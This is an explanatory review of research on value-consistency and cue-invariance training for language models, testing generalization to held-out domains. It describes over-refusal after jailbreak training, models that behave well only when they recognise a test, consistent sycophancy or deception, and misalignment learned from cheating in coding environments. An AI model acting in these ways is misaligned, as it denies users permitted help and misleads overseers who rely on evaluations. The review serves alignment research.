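# Testing Whether Value-Consistency Training Generalizes to Held-Out Domains

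## What value-consistency training is, and what a held-out test has to rule out

Value-consistency training rewards a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, for applying the same value across different prompts, roles or subject domains. It is part of post-training, the stage in which developers shape the behavior of a model that already produces fluent text. Developers usually begin post-training with a written description of the behavior they want, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, and reward the model for single answers that fit it. In value-consistency training, they compare several answers and reward agreement between them. For example, a model that warns a patient about a dangerous drug interaction but doesn't warn a borrower about a ruinous loan clause loses reward for the inconsistency, even if each answer seems acceptable on its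 own.

Nobody can write training examples for every situation in which people will use a model, so developers hope that a value trained in a few domains will carry over to the rest. This is hard to test because a model can improve on a test of values for reasons that have little to do with values. The natural place to test it is a held-out domain, which is one that developers did not use to train the model, develop the method, or choose which saved version of the model (checkpoint) to keep.

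### Values as rankings that show in choices

An experimenter needs a definition of "value" that does not depend on asking the model. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models often report good traits on questionnaires and then fail to act on them. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) starts from the psychologist Milton Rokeach's view that values are standards that guide action and become most apparent when challenged. Each of its test items contains a description of a situation, two possible actions, and two values that recommend different actions. The paper therefore treats a value as a function that takes a situation and its two actions and returns one of the actions.

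A test can show how a model ranks two values only if they conflict. When a patient asks about a drug's side effects, candour and comfort both favour answering, so a model that lists them doesn't reveal which value it ranks higher. ConflictScope, the pipeline that Liu, Ghate and colleagues introduced in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (2026), automatically generates conflicts from any list of values, uses a language model to write the user's message, and derives a ranking from the free-text replies. One of its scenarios concerns a 74-year-old nursing home resident with stage 4 pancreatic cancer who believes the condition is treatable. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) takes its conflicts from Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic human values in a circle so that neighbours have compatible goals and opposites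 have conflicting ones. It obtains 12 conflicts by pairing opposites, such as power and universalism.

A value here means a stable ranking of considerations that shows in choices. A model that puts candour first for one patient and comfort first for the next, when nothing relevant has changed, lacks the value, even if it describes honesty well. A stable ranking can still lead to different actions, since a lethal risk justifies upsetting someone in mourning and a trivial one may not. Stability is the hard part to define because someone has to judge which differences between cases are relevant, and no formula settles that. Researchers have measured several forms of stability, such as consistency across paraphrases or between multiple-choice and written answers. They use probes, which are questions or scenarios that reveal which value the model applies.

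### The objective, and two things it can mean

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, give a general objective that covers most consistency methods. In slightly simplified notation, training lowers the quantity

L(θ) = E[ d( f(x, t₁), f(x, t₂) ) ]

Here x is the input, say a question, and t₁ and t₂ are two versions of it, which may be two wordings, the question with and without a hint, or one wording with two procedures for sampling a reply. The function f is what the experimenter measures, either the model's output or its internal numerical states (activations) as it processes the text. It depends on θ, the model's adjustable parameters. The distance d is zero when the two measurements agree and grows as they diverge. E is the average over inputs and pairs of versions.

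For a simple case, let d be 0 when two answers match and 1 when they differ. If adding the user's opinion changes the model's answer on 30 of 100 questions, the loss is 0.3. If the model never changes its answer, the loss is 0. The formula doesn't use the right answers, so the method avoids the cost of labeling them.

Cue-invariance training is the most studied use of this objective. It teaches a model to answer a prompt containing an irrelevant cue as it would answer the same prompt without the cue. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) gives a simple example. The model answers "4" to the clean prompt "What is 2+2?" and is then fine-tuned to give that same answer to a wrapped prompt, which adds that a math expert usually answers 5. A variant trains the model's activations, rather than its replies, on the wrapped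 prompt to match those on the clean one. Both methods target sycophancy, where a model bends its answer to the user's opinion, and jailbreaks, where a wrapper such as a role-play gets it to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

In these experiments both prompts contain the same request, so the experimenter can compare the replies directly. This doesn't work when training for agreement on a value across domains, because a good reply about a biopsy and a good reply about a cracked beam may not share a sentence. The two prompts are also not versions of a single x, except in the abstract sense that both situations involve a grave risk and a person who would rather not hear about it. The function f must therefore extract which consideration took priority in each reply, and a judge, in practice often another language model, must decide whether the two situations pose the same conflict.

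This is easier to express in the notation of Pres and colleagues, who define a consistency function φ over any number of prompts and answers, using a relation R among the prompts and a relation S among the answers. The score is −1 when the prompts satisfy R but the answers do not satisfy S, and 0 otherwise. For cue-invariance, R holds when two prompts differ only in the cue, and S holds when the answers are equivalent. For a value, R could hold when each prompt contains a serious risk the person has overlooked, and S when each answer discloses the risk in its prompt.

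Most published experiments concern cue-invariance. If a trained model ignores a new kind of flattering hint, that is evidence about how it handles hints, and extending the conclusion to its values requires a further argument. Two studies come closer to testing values. In *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a rule for how it handles a category of requests, separately answers a request from that category, and earns reward when the answer and rule agree. Training covered eight of ten categories, but the reward depends only on agreement within a category and never compares answers from different domains. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) includes a task on safety warnings in which a frozen copy of the model has a relevant safety fact in its prompt, a second copy does not, and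 training moves the second copy's behaviour towards the first's. The training and test prompts cover separate safety domains, so the design closely resembles a held-out test for values.

### The case for training on relations, and the reply

Pres and colleagues argue that ordinary post-training, whether by imitation of example answers or by reinforcement learning, is wrong to evaluate one prompt and one answer at a time. This misses sycophancy, because each reply can look coherent and only a comparison across conversations shows that the model's position follows the user's. In their view, curated datasets fix such failures one by one but keep the assumption that answers can be judged separately. They also argue that checking whether two answers agree is much easier than composing the ideal answer, so language models can do the checking at scale, often with no outside source of truth.

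Near the end, they suggest that training on some consistency relations may lead models to respect relations absent from training, as fine-tuning on a limited set of instructions gave models a general ability to follow instructions. This is their most important claim for held-out domains, but they make it in a position paper and report no experiment to support it.

Consistency does not guarantee correctness. As Africa and Mani observe, a model can be consistently sycophantic or consistently deceptive. A model that gives the same bad answer to every version of a question has a loss of zero. For example, an assistant that reassures every patient, investor and tenant consistently ranks comfort above candour, and an objective that rewards only agreement creates no pressure to change that ranking. Training might even entrench the fault, as Africa and Mani found with models that were sycophantic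 to begin with.

A model can also do well on the training objective by giving empty answers. In the Self-CTRL experiments, Pres and colleagues saw models drift towards reporting the principle "be safe" for every situation, which is too vague to predict anything. They also note that a model satisfies the objective if it says it refuses every request and then does so.

In their position paper, Pres and colleagues acknowledge that consistency training can reach "degenerate fixed points", outcomes that satisfy the consistency measure but help nobody. They propose combining the consistency term with an ordinary objective that rewards helpful, specific answers. The Self-CTRL experiments do this with a judge that penalizes generic refusals when the model's stated rule does not call for them. This seems the right fix, but the ordinary objective may itself cause any improvement, so an experiment needs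 a comparison model trained on that objective without the consistency term. Pres and colleagues trained a baseline on judgments of behaviour made without the rule in view, and on one of their evaluations it slightly outperformed the version trained to match behaviour to the rule.

### A running example

Suppose a developer trains a model in medicine, finance and law to disclose material risks even when the news is unwelcome. A material risk is one that would change what a sensible person decides. In the medical scenario, a patient excited about a holiday asks for packing advice and mentions two medicines that are dangerous together. In the financial one, a retiree wants help with a cheerful letter about an investment that could wipe out his savings. In the legal one, a shopkeeper asks for a polite note to send with a signed lease that puts her house at risk. The developer rewards the model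 for resolving all three conflicts the same way and uses an ordinary reward term to favor disclosure.

The developer then tests the model in two held-out domains. The first is building repair, where a homeowner delighted with a newly opened-up kitchen asks about paint colours and mentions that the ceiling has started to sag where the old wall stood. In the second, the model is a software agent working with files and commands under little supervision. A manager has asked it to move customer records to a new system before Friday's announcement and post a one-line status update. Partway through, the agent discovers that the backup cannot be restored.

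Building repair keeps the form of the training scenarios, in which a person in a good mood asks a harmless question and mentions a danger in passing. The agent task removes nearly all of that. Nobody has asked for advice, and disclosure means interrupting the work or posting a status line that the manager will dislike. A model may therefore behave differently on the two tests. thezvi's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* quotes the abstract of a study on models that had learned to cheat in Anthropic's coding environments. Safety training with chat-like prompts produced good behaviour on chat-like tests, but the misalignment persisted on agentic tasks. That was ordinary safety training with no consistency objective, but the running example also moves from chat to agentic tasks.

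### Four explanations for a better score

In a hypothetical example, the disclosure rate in building repair rises from 40 to 65 percent after training. At least four things could have caused the increase.

The hoped-for explanation is value generalization, in which the trained value governs choices in new domains, even where the surface features of the probes are missing. When the model detects a serious risk, it acts on its ranking of candour above comfort, whatever the trade or format.

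Probe-matching would produce the same 25 points. In this case, the model has learned what answers the probes call for, and shows the value only where a prompt resembles a probe. For example, it might have learned to add a warning when a cheerful message contains a buried hazard. Han and colleagues report that models trained by the usual method, imitating prerecorded answers, tend to memorize the surface forms of the training prompts and generalize poorly, which is some reason to take this possibility seriously. Testing on a new subject does not rule out probe-matching if the experimenter wrote the building scenarios from the same template as the medical ones.

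The gain may also be a side effect that any fine-tuning would produce. Further training can make replies longer or more cautious, and a longer reply has more room for a warning. A self-training control tests for this by fine-tuning a model on its own ordinary outputs with no consistency objective. Africa and Mani ran this control with one plain completion per prompt and no scoring or selection. For some faults, it led to improvement about as reliably as several consistency methods did.

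A model may also behave well only when it recognizes a test. This depends on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell tests from real use, whether or not it says so or acts on it. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that strong consistency pressure could favour a stable internal representation of the model itself, which might help it recognize evaluations. They also acknowledge that a model could become consistent through an unsafe policy, such as appearing aligned under scrutiny, but they think deception becomes harder to sustain as the consistency constraints cover more situations. Good pre-release results can be misleading. Anthropic, reviewing cybersecurity incidents that involved its own models, wrote in 2026 that its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment of that severity. Audits can miss such misalignment for reasons other than test recognition.

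For the running example, the explanations make these predictions:

| Explanation | Building repair, worded like the training probes | Software agent, risk buried in the work | Self-training control | Same tasks with fewer signs of a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value generalization | More disclosure | More disclosure | Little or no gain | Gain remains |
| Probe-matching | More disclosure | Little or no gain | Little or no gain | Gain remains only if the wording still resembles a probe |
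| Side effect of any fine-tuning | More disclosure | Possibly more disclosure | Similar gain | Gain remains |
| Good behaviour only in recognized tests | More disclosure | More disclosure if the task looks like a test | Little or no gain | Gain shrinks or disappears |

The building-repair column is the same for all four explanations, so a better score there does not, on its own, favour any of them. The other columns differ, but they rarely single out one explanation, because several can be true of the same model. For example, if the self-training control gains 10 of the 25 points, about 15 are left to attribute to the consistency objective, and some of those may still come from probe-matching.

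The model may also fail the agent task because it never worked out that the broken backup endangers the customer records. Its silence would then reflect a lack of skill and be weak evidence of how it ranks candour and comfort. The experimenter can check by giving the same model the same logs and asking directly whether anything in them is dangerous. If the model identifies the risk when asked but leaves it out of the status line when working, the failure reflects its values.

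## Measurements of how consistently models apply values

A trial needs a baseline, which is a measurement of the same model before training, on the same scenarios and with the same scoring. In the running example, the disclosure rate in building repair rose from 40 to 65 percent. If the untrained model had already disclosed the risk in 97 percent of the scenarios, training could have added at most 3 points, and a small trial could easily have missed a gain of that size. Without a baseline, the developer might then have concluded that the value failed to transfer, when the scenarios left little room for improvement. Each held-out domain needs its own baseline because the starting rates may differ widely.

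Researchers have measured value consistency in many models that had no consistency training. Their results range from near-perfect agreement to almost none, and much of that variation comes from how they asked the questions.

### Agreement across wordings, formats and languages

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) was an early test of whether a model's answers stay similar across paraphrases of one question, different questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and English, Chinese, German and Japanese. GPT-4 generated more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics, or 3,793 questions on 180 topics if translations aren't counted separately. The researchers and paid annotators checked the questions. For comparison, 165 people answered controversial questions about American topics, some answering related questions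 and others paraphrases.

For each multiple-choice question, the researchers recorded how much probability the model gave to each answer, such as 80 percent to supporting legal euthanasia and 20 percent to opposing it. They then found the distribution closest to all of the model's answers and averaged the answers' distances from it. The result is 0 if the model gives the same probabilities every time. It reaches about 0.46 if the model alternates between giving 100 percent to support and 100 percent to opposition.

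On related questions about a topic, Llama 3 averaged 0.19 and the human participants averaged 0.29. Llama 3's scores varied widely by topic, with 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia. It was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones, while GPT-4o showed the smallest difference, about 17 percent. A trial that used uncontroversial topics would therefore start near maximum consistency. On controversial topics, a perfect score may be the wrong target because, as Moore and colleagues point out, someone can object to euthanasia on moral grounds without wanting the law to forbid it.

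The comparison with people probably makes the models look more consistent than it should. People gave yes-or-no answers, so anyone who said yes to one question and no to the next counted as having reversed completely. A model that moved from 55 percent support to 45 percent also reversed its preferred answer, but its score barely changed. A model that gives 50 percent to each side of every question would even score as perfectly consistent, though it favors neither side. This may partly explain why base models, which have not had post-training, were mostly more consistent than their fine-tuned versions, though Moore and colleagues leave the cause open.

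In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) found that post-training had the opposite effect on a different measure. They compared the values behind a model's short decisions with those in its longer answers, using 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status, which sets honesty and courage against privacy and independence. They ranked the values in the short answers by treating each dilemma as a match between two teams of values and updating each value's rating with an algorithm that Microsoft built for online games. For the long answers, they asked the model for 5, 10 or 20 arguments, most important first, and recorded how early each value appeared.

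The two rankings correlated weakly in all five model families, and post-training generally improved the match modestly. Rankings from 10 and 20 arguments agreed with each other better than either did with rankings from 5, so the number of arguments affected which values a model appeared to hold. Consistency was lower on survey questions about subjects such as crime and automation than on everyday dilemmas, and post-training did not reliably improve it on the survey questions.

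These models were small (fewer than 10 billion parameters), and some of the mismatch is noise. When Nair and Wang sampled ten long answers to the same prompts from OLMo-7B, the rankings did not agree well with one another, and rankings that unstable cannot correlate strongly with any other measurement. Base models may also do badly because they are worse at following instructions to rank arguments. An experimenter can separate these problems from a real conflict between formats by repeating each measurement before training. The agreement between repeats shows how much agreement to expect between formats.

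### Stated values and choices

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared models' choices with their answers to a standard questionnaire on Schwartz's ten basic values. They collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit about careers, money, education, relationships and everyday ethics. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote possible actions for each request, each expressing one of the ten values, and the researchers arranged these into 15,000 four-option questions. The correlation between questionnaire scores and choices was 0.32 across ten models and 0.41 for 47 human participants.

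Failure to recognize the values explains little of this gap. When asked to pick the option that best expressed a named value, four of the models were right 88.7 percent of the time on average. Accuracy fell when the models had to answer as a person who held the value, but by at most 6.6 points, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on achievement. The questionnaire may contribute to the gap, since rewording it changed the models' scores about four times as much, in relative terms, as rewording the scenarios did. A correlation over only ten values is also a rough estimate.

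In the same experiment, one of the few to compare domains, the models' choices about relationships and ethics fell into one cluster, and their choices about careers, money and education fell into another. Huang and colleagues conclude that models apply different values to interpersonal dilemmas. This difference may be sensible rather than inconsistent, because putting benevolence first makes more sense in a quarrel between siblings than in choosing a pension. A baseline for value-consistency training would need to present the same conflict at similar stakes in every domain, and advice requests from Reddit don't do that.

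The gap between the values a model states and the values its choices imply also depends on which answers the experimenter allows. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to rank 16 values in the abstract, then inferred a second ranking from their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When models had to choose between two options in both parts, Llama 3.1 405B's two rankings correlated at about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the researchers allowed "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract part and excluded those answers from the ranking. Allowing them in the dilemmas as well lowered the correlation to around zero or below for many models, because the models declined to choose so often that few choices remained to rank.

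Changing the answer options raised one model's score by half a point on a scale with a maximum of 1, without any training. A trial should therefore fix the options in advance and report how often the model declines to choose before and after training. Otherwise, training that only made the model more willing to say "depends" could look like a change in its values. Mahajan and colleagues also tried putting the model's own stated ranking in its instructions before the dilemmas, as an alternative to training. This rarely improved the match between the ranking and the model's choices, and made it worse for every Claude model they tried.

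In all of these tests, the model chooses from a list. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead contains 4,335 tasks in which a model uses tools in a simulated environment and its actions favour one of two conflicting values. The task descriptions don't state the conflict. Psychologists checked the tasks, and a language model scored the full record of the agent's actions. When the researchers gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks, the two formats produced clearly different value profiles. The developer in the running example therefore cannot estimate the software agent's baseline by asking the model in a chat window what it would do.

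Scores also depend on an agent's harness, the program that supplies the model's tools and instructions and feeds back the results of its actions. Dong and colleagues ran three models in four harnesses and found that the harness changed scores by amounts comparable to the differences between model families. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, conformity ranked seventh of ten values in a plain harness and second in OpenClaw, a popular open-source one. The effects also differed by model, so experimenters cannot correct for a harness by subtracting a fixed amount and have to run the trained and untrained models in the same one.

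Even with a fixed harness, a profile averaged over tasks in 16 domains doesn't show whether a model ranks values the same way in each domain, which is information the training objective requires. A model that puts honesty first in half the domains and last in the other half would get the same middling average as one that treats honesty as moderately important in all of them. Rankings within each domain would distinguish the two models.

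### Writing a case and then judging it

*VALCON* (Wu, Zheng et al., 2026) measures consistency between two roles that one model often plays, producing text and judging it. It uses 158 principles in three groups: survival, social order, and civility and progress. For each principle, the model writes about 100 cases, each with a user's question and an assistant's answer. The model must make roughly half of the answers comply with the principle and half violate it, and label each one accordingly. The experimenters then clear the context, so the model can no longer see its label or instructions, and ask it whether the answer complies.

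The raw score is the share of cases in which the judgment matches the intended label. The balanced score takes that share separately for intended compliant cases and intended violations and averages the two:

balanced score = ½ (share matched among compliant cases + share matched among violations)

Qwen3-14B's results show why the balanced score is necessary. Its raw score was 93.49 percent, but only 9.23 percent of its cases were violations, despite the instruction to make about half of them violations. A judge that approved every case would have scored 90.77 percent. The balanced score was 67.55 percent, and these figures imply that the model matched about 99 percent of its compliant cases but only 36 percent of its violations. Qwen3-4B did worse. Its raw score of 90.20 percent was slightly below what approving every case would have scored, and its balanced score was 50.92 percent, close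 to the 50 percent that approving every case always gets.

One-sided answers can inflate any measure of agreement in this way. If the developer in the running example tested only scenarios with a serious hidden risk, a model that added a warning to every reply would look perfectly consistent. Including scenarios with a trivial risk or none would show that the model adds warnings regardless of the risk.

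A low balanced score can come from cases that don't fit their intended labels, so it doesn't show that a model applies its values inconsistently. Wu and colleagues audited 200 disagreements without showing the auditors which label was which, and traced 164 of them, or 82 percent, to this kind of mismatch at the writing stage. In one, MiniMax-M2 had to write an answer that violated a principle about the right to life and health. Its answer encouraged a friend to try extreme sports but stressed safety precautions, and it later judged the answer compliant, which seems reasonable. Another 30 disagreements, or 15 percent, came from the judge reversing a sound label. In one, Hunyuan-T1 wrote a scene in which two roommates get into a physical fight, then later excused the fight as self-defence. Of the remaining six cases, four were ambiguous, one was a refusal and one stayed unresolved.

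The prompt probably caused some of the bad cases. It required models to write violations without illegal content, violence, hate speech or breaches of privacy, which leaves few ways to violate a principle about physical safety. Of the 149 disagreements over intended violations, 141 arose at the writing stage. For intended compliant cases, 23 disagreements were due to writing and 24 to judging. These proportions describe the sampled disagreements, not the error rate of any one model.

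The results for Qwen3-Next-80B fit this account. Its instruct version scored 71.04 percent raw, against 98.91 percent for the version that reasons at length before answering. But on a separate set of difficult cases written by other models, the instruct version judged 94.23 percent correctly and the reasoning version 91.27 percent. The instruct version's low raw score therefore seems to come mainly from writing violations on request, so training it to judge better would probably help little.

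The strongest models have almost no room to improve on this measure. GPT-5.1 scored 99.80 percent raw and 99.79 percent balanced with Chinese prompts. Training could therefore make its values far more stable without visibly changing the score.

### A training experiment and its baselines

Wu and colleagues also tried to improve three small models by adding a term to ordinary fine-tuning. The term fits the general consistency objective, applied to the model's activations. It penalizes the squared distance, at one layer, between the model's activations for a case it wrote and those for a matching case from another source. The rest of the training teaches the model to label cases correctly and counts mistakes on violations more heavily.

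They compared this with plain fine-tuning on the same kind of data and with a matched version that kept the heavier weighting but dropped the extra term. The table gives the percentage of violations each model judged correctly, followed by its accuracy on all cases.

| Model | Untrained | Plain fine-tuning | Weighting only | Weighting plus consistency term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36.62 / 56.06 | 40.85 / 57.32 | 26.48 / 45.21 | 45.92 / 58.87 |
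| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.21 / 70.14 | 44.51 / 70.42 | 62.54 / 72.39 | 62.82 / 72.39 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70.06 / 81.38 | 69.58 / 78.03 | 69.86 / 77.89 | 73.24 / 82.25 |

On violations, the full method beat plain fine-tuning by 5.07, 18.31 and 3.66 points. It beat weighting alone by 19.44, 0.28 and 3.38 points.

The two large gains are due in large part to controls that performed worse than the untrained models. Plain fine-tuning made Qwen3-1.7B 10.7 points worse at recognizing violations, which accounts for more than half of the 18.31-point advantage. Weighting alone made Qwen3-0.6B 10.1 points worse, which is odd because weighting is meant to help with violations. Against the untrained models, the full method gained 9.30, 7.61 and 3.18 points. Weighting alone explains all but 0.28 points of the gain for Qwen3-1.7B. The test contains about 355 violations, so 0.28 points is one case, and the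 3.38 points for Llama is 12. An accuracy of 70 percent on a set of that size has a standard error of about 2.4 points, before allowing for differences between training runs.

Part of the improvement also came from the models becoming more likely to label cases as violations. All three were less accurate on compliant cases after training. Across all cases, with violations and compliant cases counted equally, the gains over the untrained models shrink to 2.81, 2.25 and 0.87 points.

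The results for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, also call for caution. Its score on violations before training is 36.62 percent in the table but 6.52 percent in the paper's main benchmark results, on the same test. That 30-point difference is larger than any effect of training in the experiment. Whatever the cause, taking the baseline from one set of results and the trained score from the other would show a large gain that is mostly spurious.

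Wu and colleagues also measured the gap between a model's internal states when it writes and when it judges. At each layer, they took the state at the last token in each role and averaged the squared distance between them. At the layer they targeted, the full method reduced this gap by 53 percent in Qwen3-0.6B, 37 percent in Qwen3-1.7B and 5 percent in Llama. But plain fine-tuning also reduced it by 33 percent in Qwen3-1.7B, while making that model much worse at recognizing violations. A smaller gap is therefore poor evidence that a model applies a principle better, and the researchers treat it only as an associated signal.

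The experiment tested models on new cases but no new principles. The models trained on 15,800 clear-cut cases, or a 60 percent sample of them for the two Qwen models. These cases were selected because the model that wrote each one later agreed with its own label at high stated confidence. The test used 710 harder cases, drawn from those on which models had disagreed with themselves and three frontier models had then agreed on a label. The two selection rules keep individual cases from appearing in both sets, but the training set covers all 158 principles, and the test cases come from the same list. Both sets also used the same format, a question and an answer for the model to label.

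The experiment therefore tests whether training on easy cases helps with difficult ones under familiar principles. It measures accuracy against labels that other models agreed on, so it does not show whether the trained models became more consistent between writing and judging. The taxonomy would support a more demanding split, in which a developer could train on the principles for survival and social order, keep those for civility and progress out of training and checkpoint selection, and score both writing and judging before and after training.

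## Experiments that hold out the misleading cue or the task

Wu and colleagues tested their models on new cases under familiar principles, whereas experiments on cue-invariance hold out the misleading cue, the set of questions, or both. These experiments are easier to score than any test of values because the desired behaviour is always the same. The earliest one includes a self-training control, which many later ones lack.

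### One trained cue and eight new ones

In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) tried to fix a problem with chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. A hint in the prompt can lead the model to a different answer, which it justifies without mentioning the hint. For example, GPT-3.5 reasoned that oil spills leave plants with fewer nutrients, but when the prompt favoured the opposite answer, it reasoned that oil breaks down and leaves them with more.

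The researchers saved GPT-3.5-Turbo's replies to multiple-choice questions with no hint, then fine-tuned it to give the same replies when the user suggested an answer. They chose the suggested answer at random, so it was sometimes correct. If it had always been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid the user's suggestion rather than ignore it.

Training used 10,000 pairs of prompts and replies, half of them with chain-of-thought, from three collections of science and reasoning questions. The researchers mixed in 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve the model's general abilities. The test covered eight cues that training had not included, and for most cues the test questions came from four other collections, so the experiment held out the cue and the task together.

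Their self-training control used the same amount of text and the same mix of instructions but paired the model's replies with the clean prompts. The researchers averaged the results of each kind of training over eight runs.

Their main measure is the biased reasoning rate:

biased reasoning rate = P(cued wrong answer | wrapped prompt) − P(same wrong answer | clean prompt)

On the held-out questions, the untrained model chose the user's wrong suggestion 35.5 percent of the time, and it chose the same answer 12.5 percent of the time when the user made no suggestion. Its biased reasoning rate is the difference, 23 percent, which excludes errors the model would have made anyway. Two cues don't point to a particular answer, so for those the researchers counted how often the model changed its answer and assumed that an unbiased model never would.

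Consistency training reduced the rate for the trained cue from 23 to 3 percent, while self-training reduced it to 16 percent. The table gives the percentage rates for the eight new cues.

| Held-out cue | Untrained | Self-training control | Consistency training | Points below control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 | 22 |
| An example in the prompt gives a wrong answer to the same question | 36 | 28 | 10 | 18 |
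| A black square marks correct answers in the examples, then a wrong one | 52 | 34 | 21 | 13 |
| Prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 | 13 |
| Examples suggest judging a bet by its outcome | 34 | 33 | 25 | 8 |
| Model must explain a wrong answer inserted as its own | 33 | 32 | 25 | 7 |
| Prompt contains an irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Two options appear in a different order | 51 | 48 | 49 | −1 |
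| Average | 43 | 38 | 27 | 11 |

The paper reports a headline 37 percent reduction in biased reasoning on held-out cues, comparing the trained model with the untrained one. But self-training alone, which fine-tunes the model on its own answers, lowered the average from 43 to 38, roughly a third of that improvement. Relative to this self-trained control, consistency training reduced biased reasoning by about 29 percent on held-out cues and about 81 percent on the trained cue. Both figures come from held-out questions, so the difference between them is due to changing the cue.

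### How far the effect spreads

Two of the eight cues account for almost half of the advantage over the control. One is "Are you sure?", another kind of sycophancy. The other is a wrong answer in the examples, which resembles the trained cue because it also presents a particular answer as correct. Similarity doesn't fully explain the advantage, because it was only 7 points when an answer was inserted as the model's own, which also presents a wrong option as correct. Chua and colleagues saw no obvious pattern among the cues that improved.

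They report that the advantage over the control is statistically significant for seven of the eight cues. Those tests check whether the result would hold for more questions with the same cue, but a developer worried about unknown cues needs to know how much the effect varies between cues. If the eight cues are treated as a random sample of all the cues a model might encounter, a rough calculation gives an average advantage of about 11 points, with a 95 percent interval from about 5 to 17. For a single new cue, the corresponding range runs from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 29. These ranges are only a guide because the researchers didn't pick the cues at random, but they show that results from eight cues can't precisely predict the effect on a new one.

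The cues may also not have been strictly held out. The researchers chose the learning rate early in the project, partly for its effect on bias. If they measured that effect on any of the eight cues, those cues influenced the method.

The clear failure was positional bias, where the model changes its preference between two pieces of writing when they swap places. Chua and colleagues suggest that training didn't help because the prompt contains no misleading text for the model to ignore. Their method also can't train against this bias directly, because it needs a clean prompt, one without the source of bias, and two options always appear in some order. Value-consistency training has the same difficulty, since neither of two scenarios from different domains is the clean version of the other.

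Training on varied cues also generalized much better than training on a single phrasing. The researchers used 64 paraphrases of the user's suggestion written by GPT-4, added a negated version, and varied the suggestion's position in the prompt. This lowered the average rate on held-out cues to 0.63 of its original value, while a single phrasing lowered it only to 0.80. Self-training, the control, lowered it to 0.88, so the single phrasing kept only about a third of the advantage over the control, possibly because a model that sees one sentence thousands of times mostly learns to ignore that sentence.

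The researchers also checked whether the trained model answered more consistently when they reworded a question. They gave it ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions and measured the entropy of its answers, which is 0 bits if the answer never changes and 1 bit if it splits evenly between two options. The untrained model scored 1.01 bits, while the consistency-trained model and the control both scored slightly worse, at 1.10. Training the model to ignore hints therefore did not make its answers more consistent across paraphrases, although there was room to improve, since GPT-4 scored 0.76.

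Biased reasoning is harder for a person to catch when it argues convincingly for the wrong answer. Chua and colleagues read replies to one set of difficult questions without knowing which model had written them. They found coherent but biased reasoning in 27.2 percent of the untrained model's replies, 21.9 percent of the control's and 15.1 percent of the trained model's. The consistency objective therefore accounts for about 7 of the 12 points between the untrained and trained models. That 7-point difference is roughly twice its standard error, which makes it much weaker evidence than the 12-point difference.

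The side effects were mostly small. Accuracy on clean questions fell from 62.9 to 61.5 percent, and the control scored 61.1 percent. But on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistakes, accuracy fell from 52.4 to 45.0 percent. The model may have learned to discount what users write even when the task depends on it.

### Training outputs or activations

Irpan and colleagues applied the same method to four Gemma models and to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared it with training that penalizes the squared distance between the activations on the two prompts, averaged over all layers. The penalty applies only to the text that both prompts share at the end, because matching every position made training unstable.

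Before any training, the researchers tested whether matching activations could work in principle. They ran Gemma 2 2B on wrapped prompts, which include a user's wrong suggestion, while overwriting its activations with those from the clean prompts, which leave the suggestion out. The model resisted the suggestion 86 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent normally.

For sycophancy, they used the same training collections as Chua and colleagues and tested the models on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. The test held out the questions but kept the same kind of cue, a user who favours a particular answer. Both methods helped the four Gemma models resist wrong suggestions about 10 to 15 percentage points more often. Gemini already resisted 86.0 percent of them, which left less room for improvement. The measure doesn't subtract how often a model picks the same wrong answer without the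 suggestion, so it isn't directly comparable with the biased reasoning rate.

In the jailbreak experiment, Irpan and colleagues trained models on harmful requests that the models refused when asked plainly but answered when an attack surrounded the request. They tested the models on requests from other datasets, using some attacks from training and some new ones. They report one combined score for both kinds of attack, so the size of the effect on new attacks is unknown. The table gives their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in percent.

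| Measure | Untrained | Output-level training | Activation-level training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists the user's wrong suggestion | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |
| Accuracy on clean MMLU questions | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |
| Jailbreak success on ClearHarm | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 |
| Jailbreak success on WildguardTest | 47.2 | 8.4 | 24.0 |
| Answers harmless requests in XSTest | 89.5 | 77.9 | 81.4 |
| Answers harmless requests in WildJailbreak | 98.1 | 73.1 | 95.2 |

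Output-level training nearly eliminated successful attacks on ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests. But the model also refused about 27 percent of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, up from about 2 percent. These requests are designed to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see a lower refusal rate. Refusals probably increased because every target reply in the training data was a refusal. Training on wrapped versions of harmless requests, paired with the model's helpful answers to the clean versions, would have penalized needless refusals. Irpan and colleagues left such data out to compare the methods in isolation and expect adding it to solve the problem.

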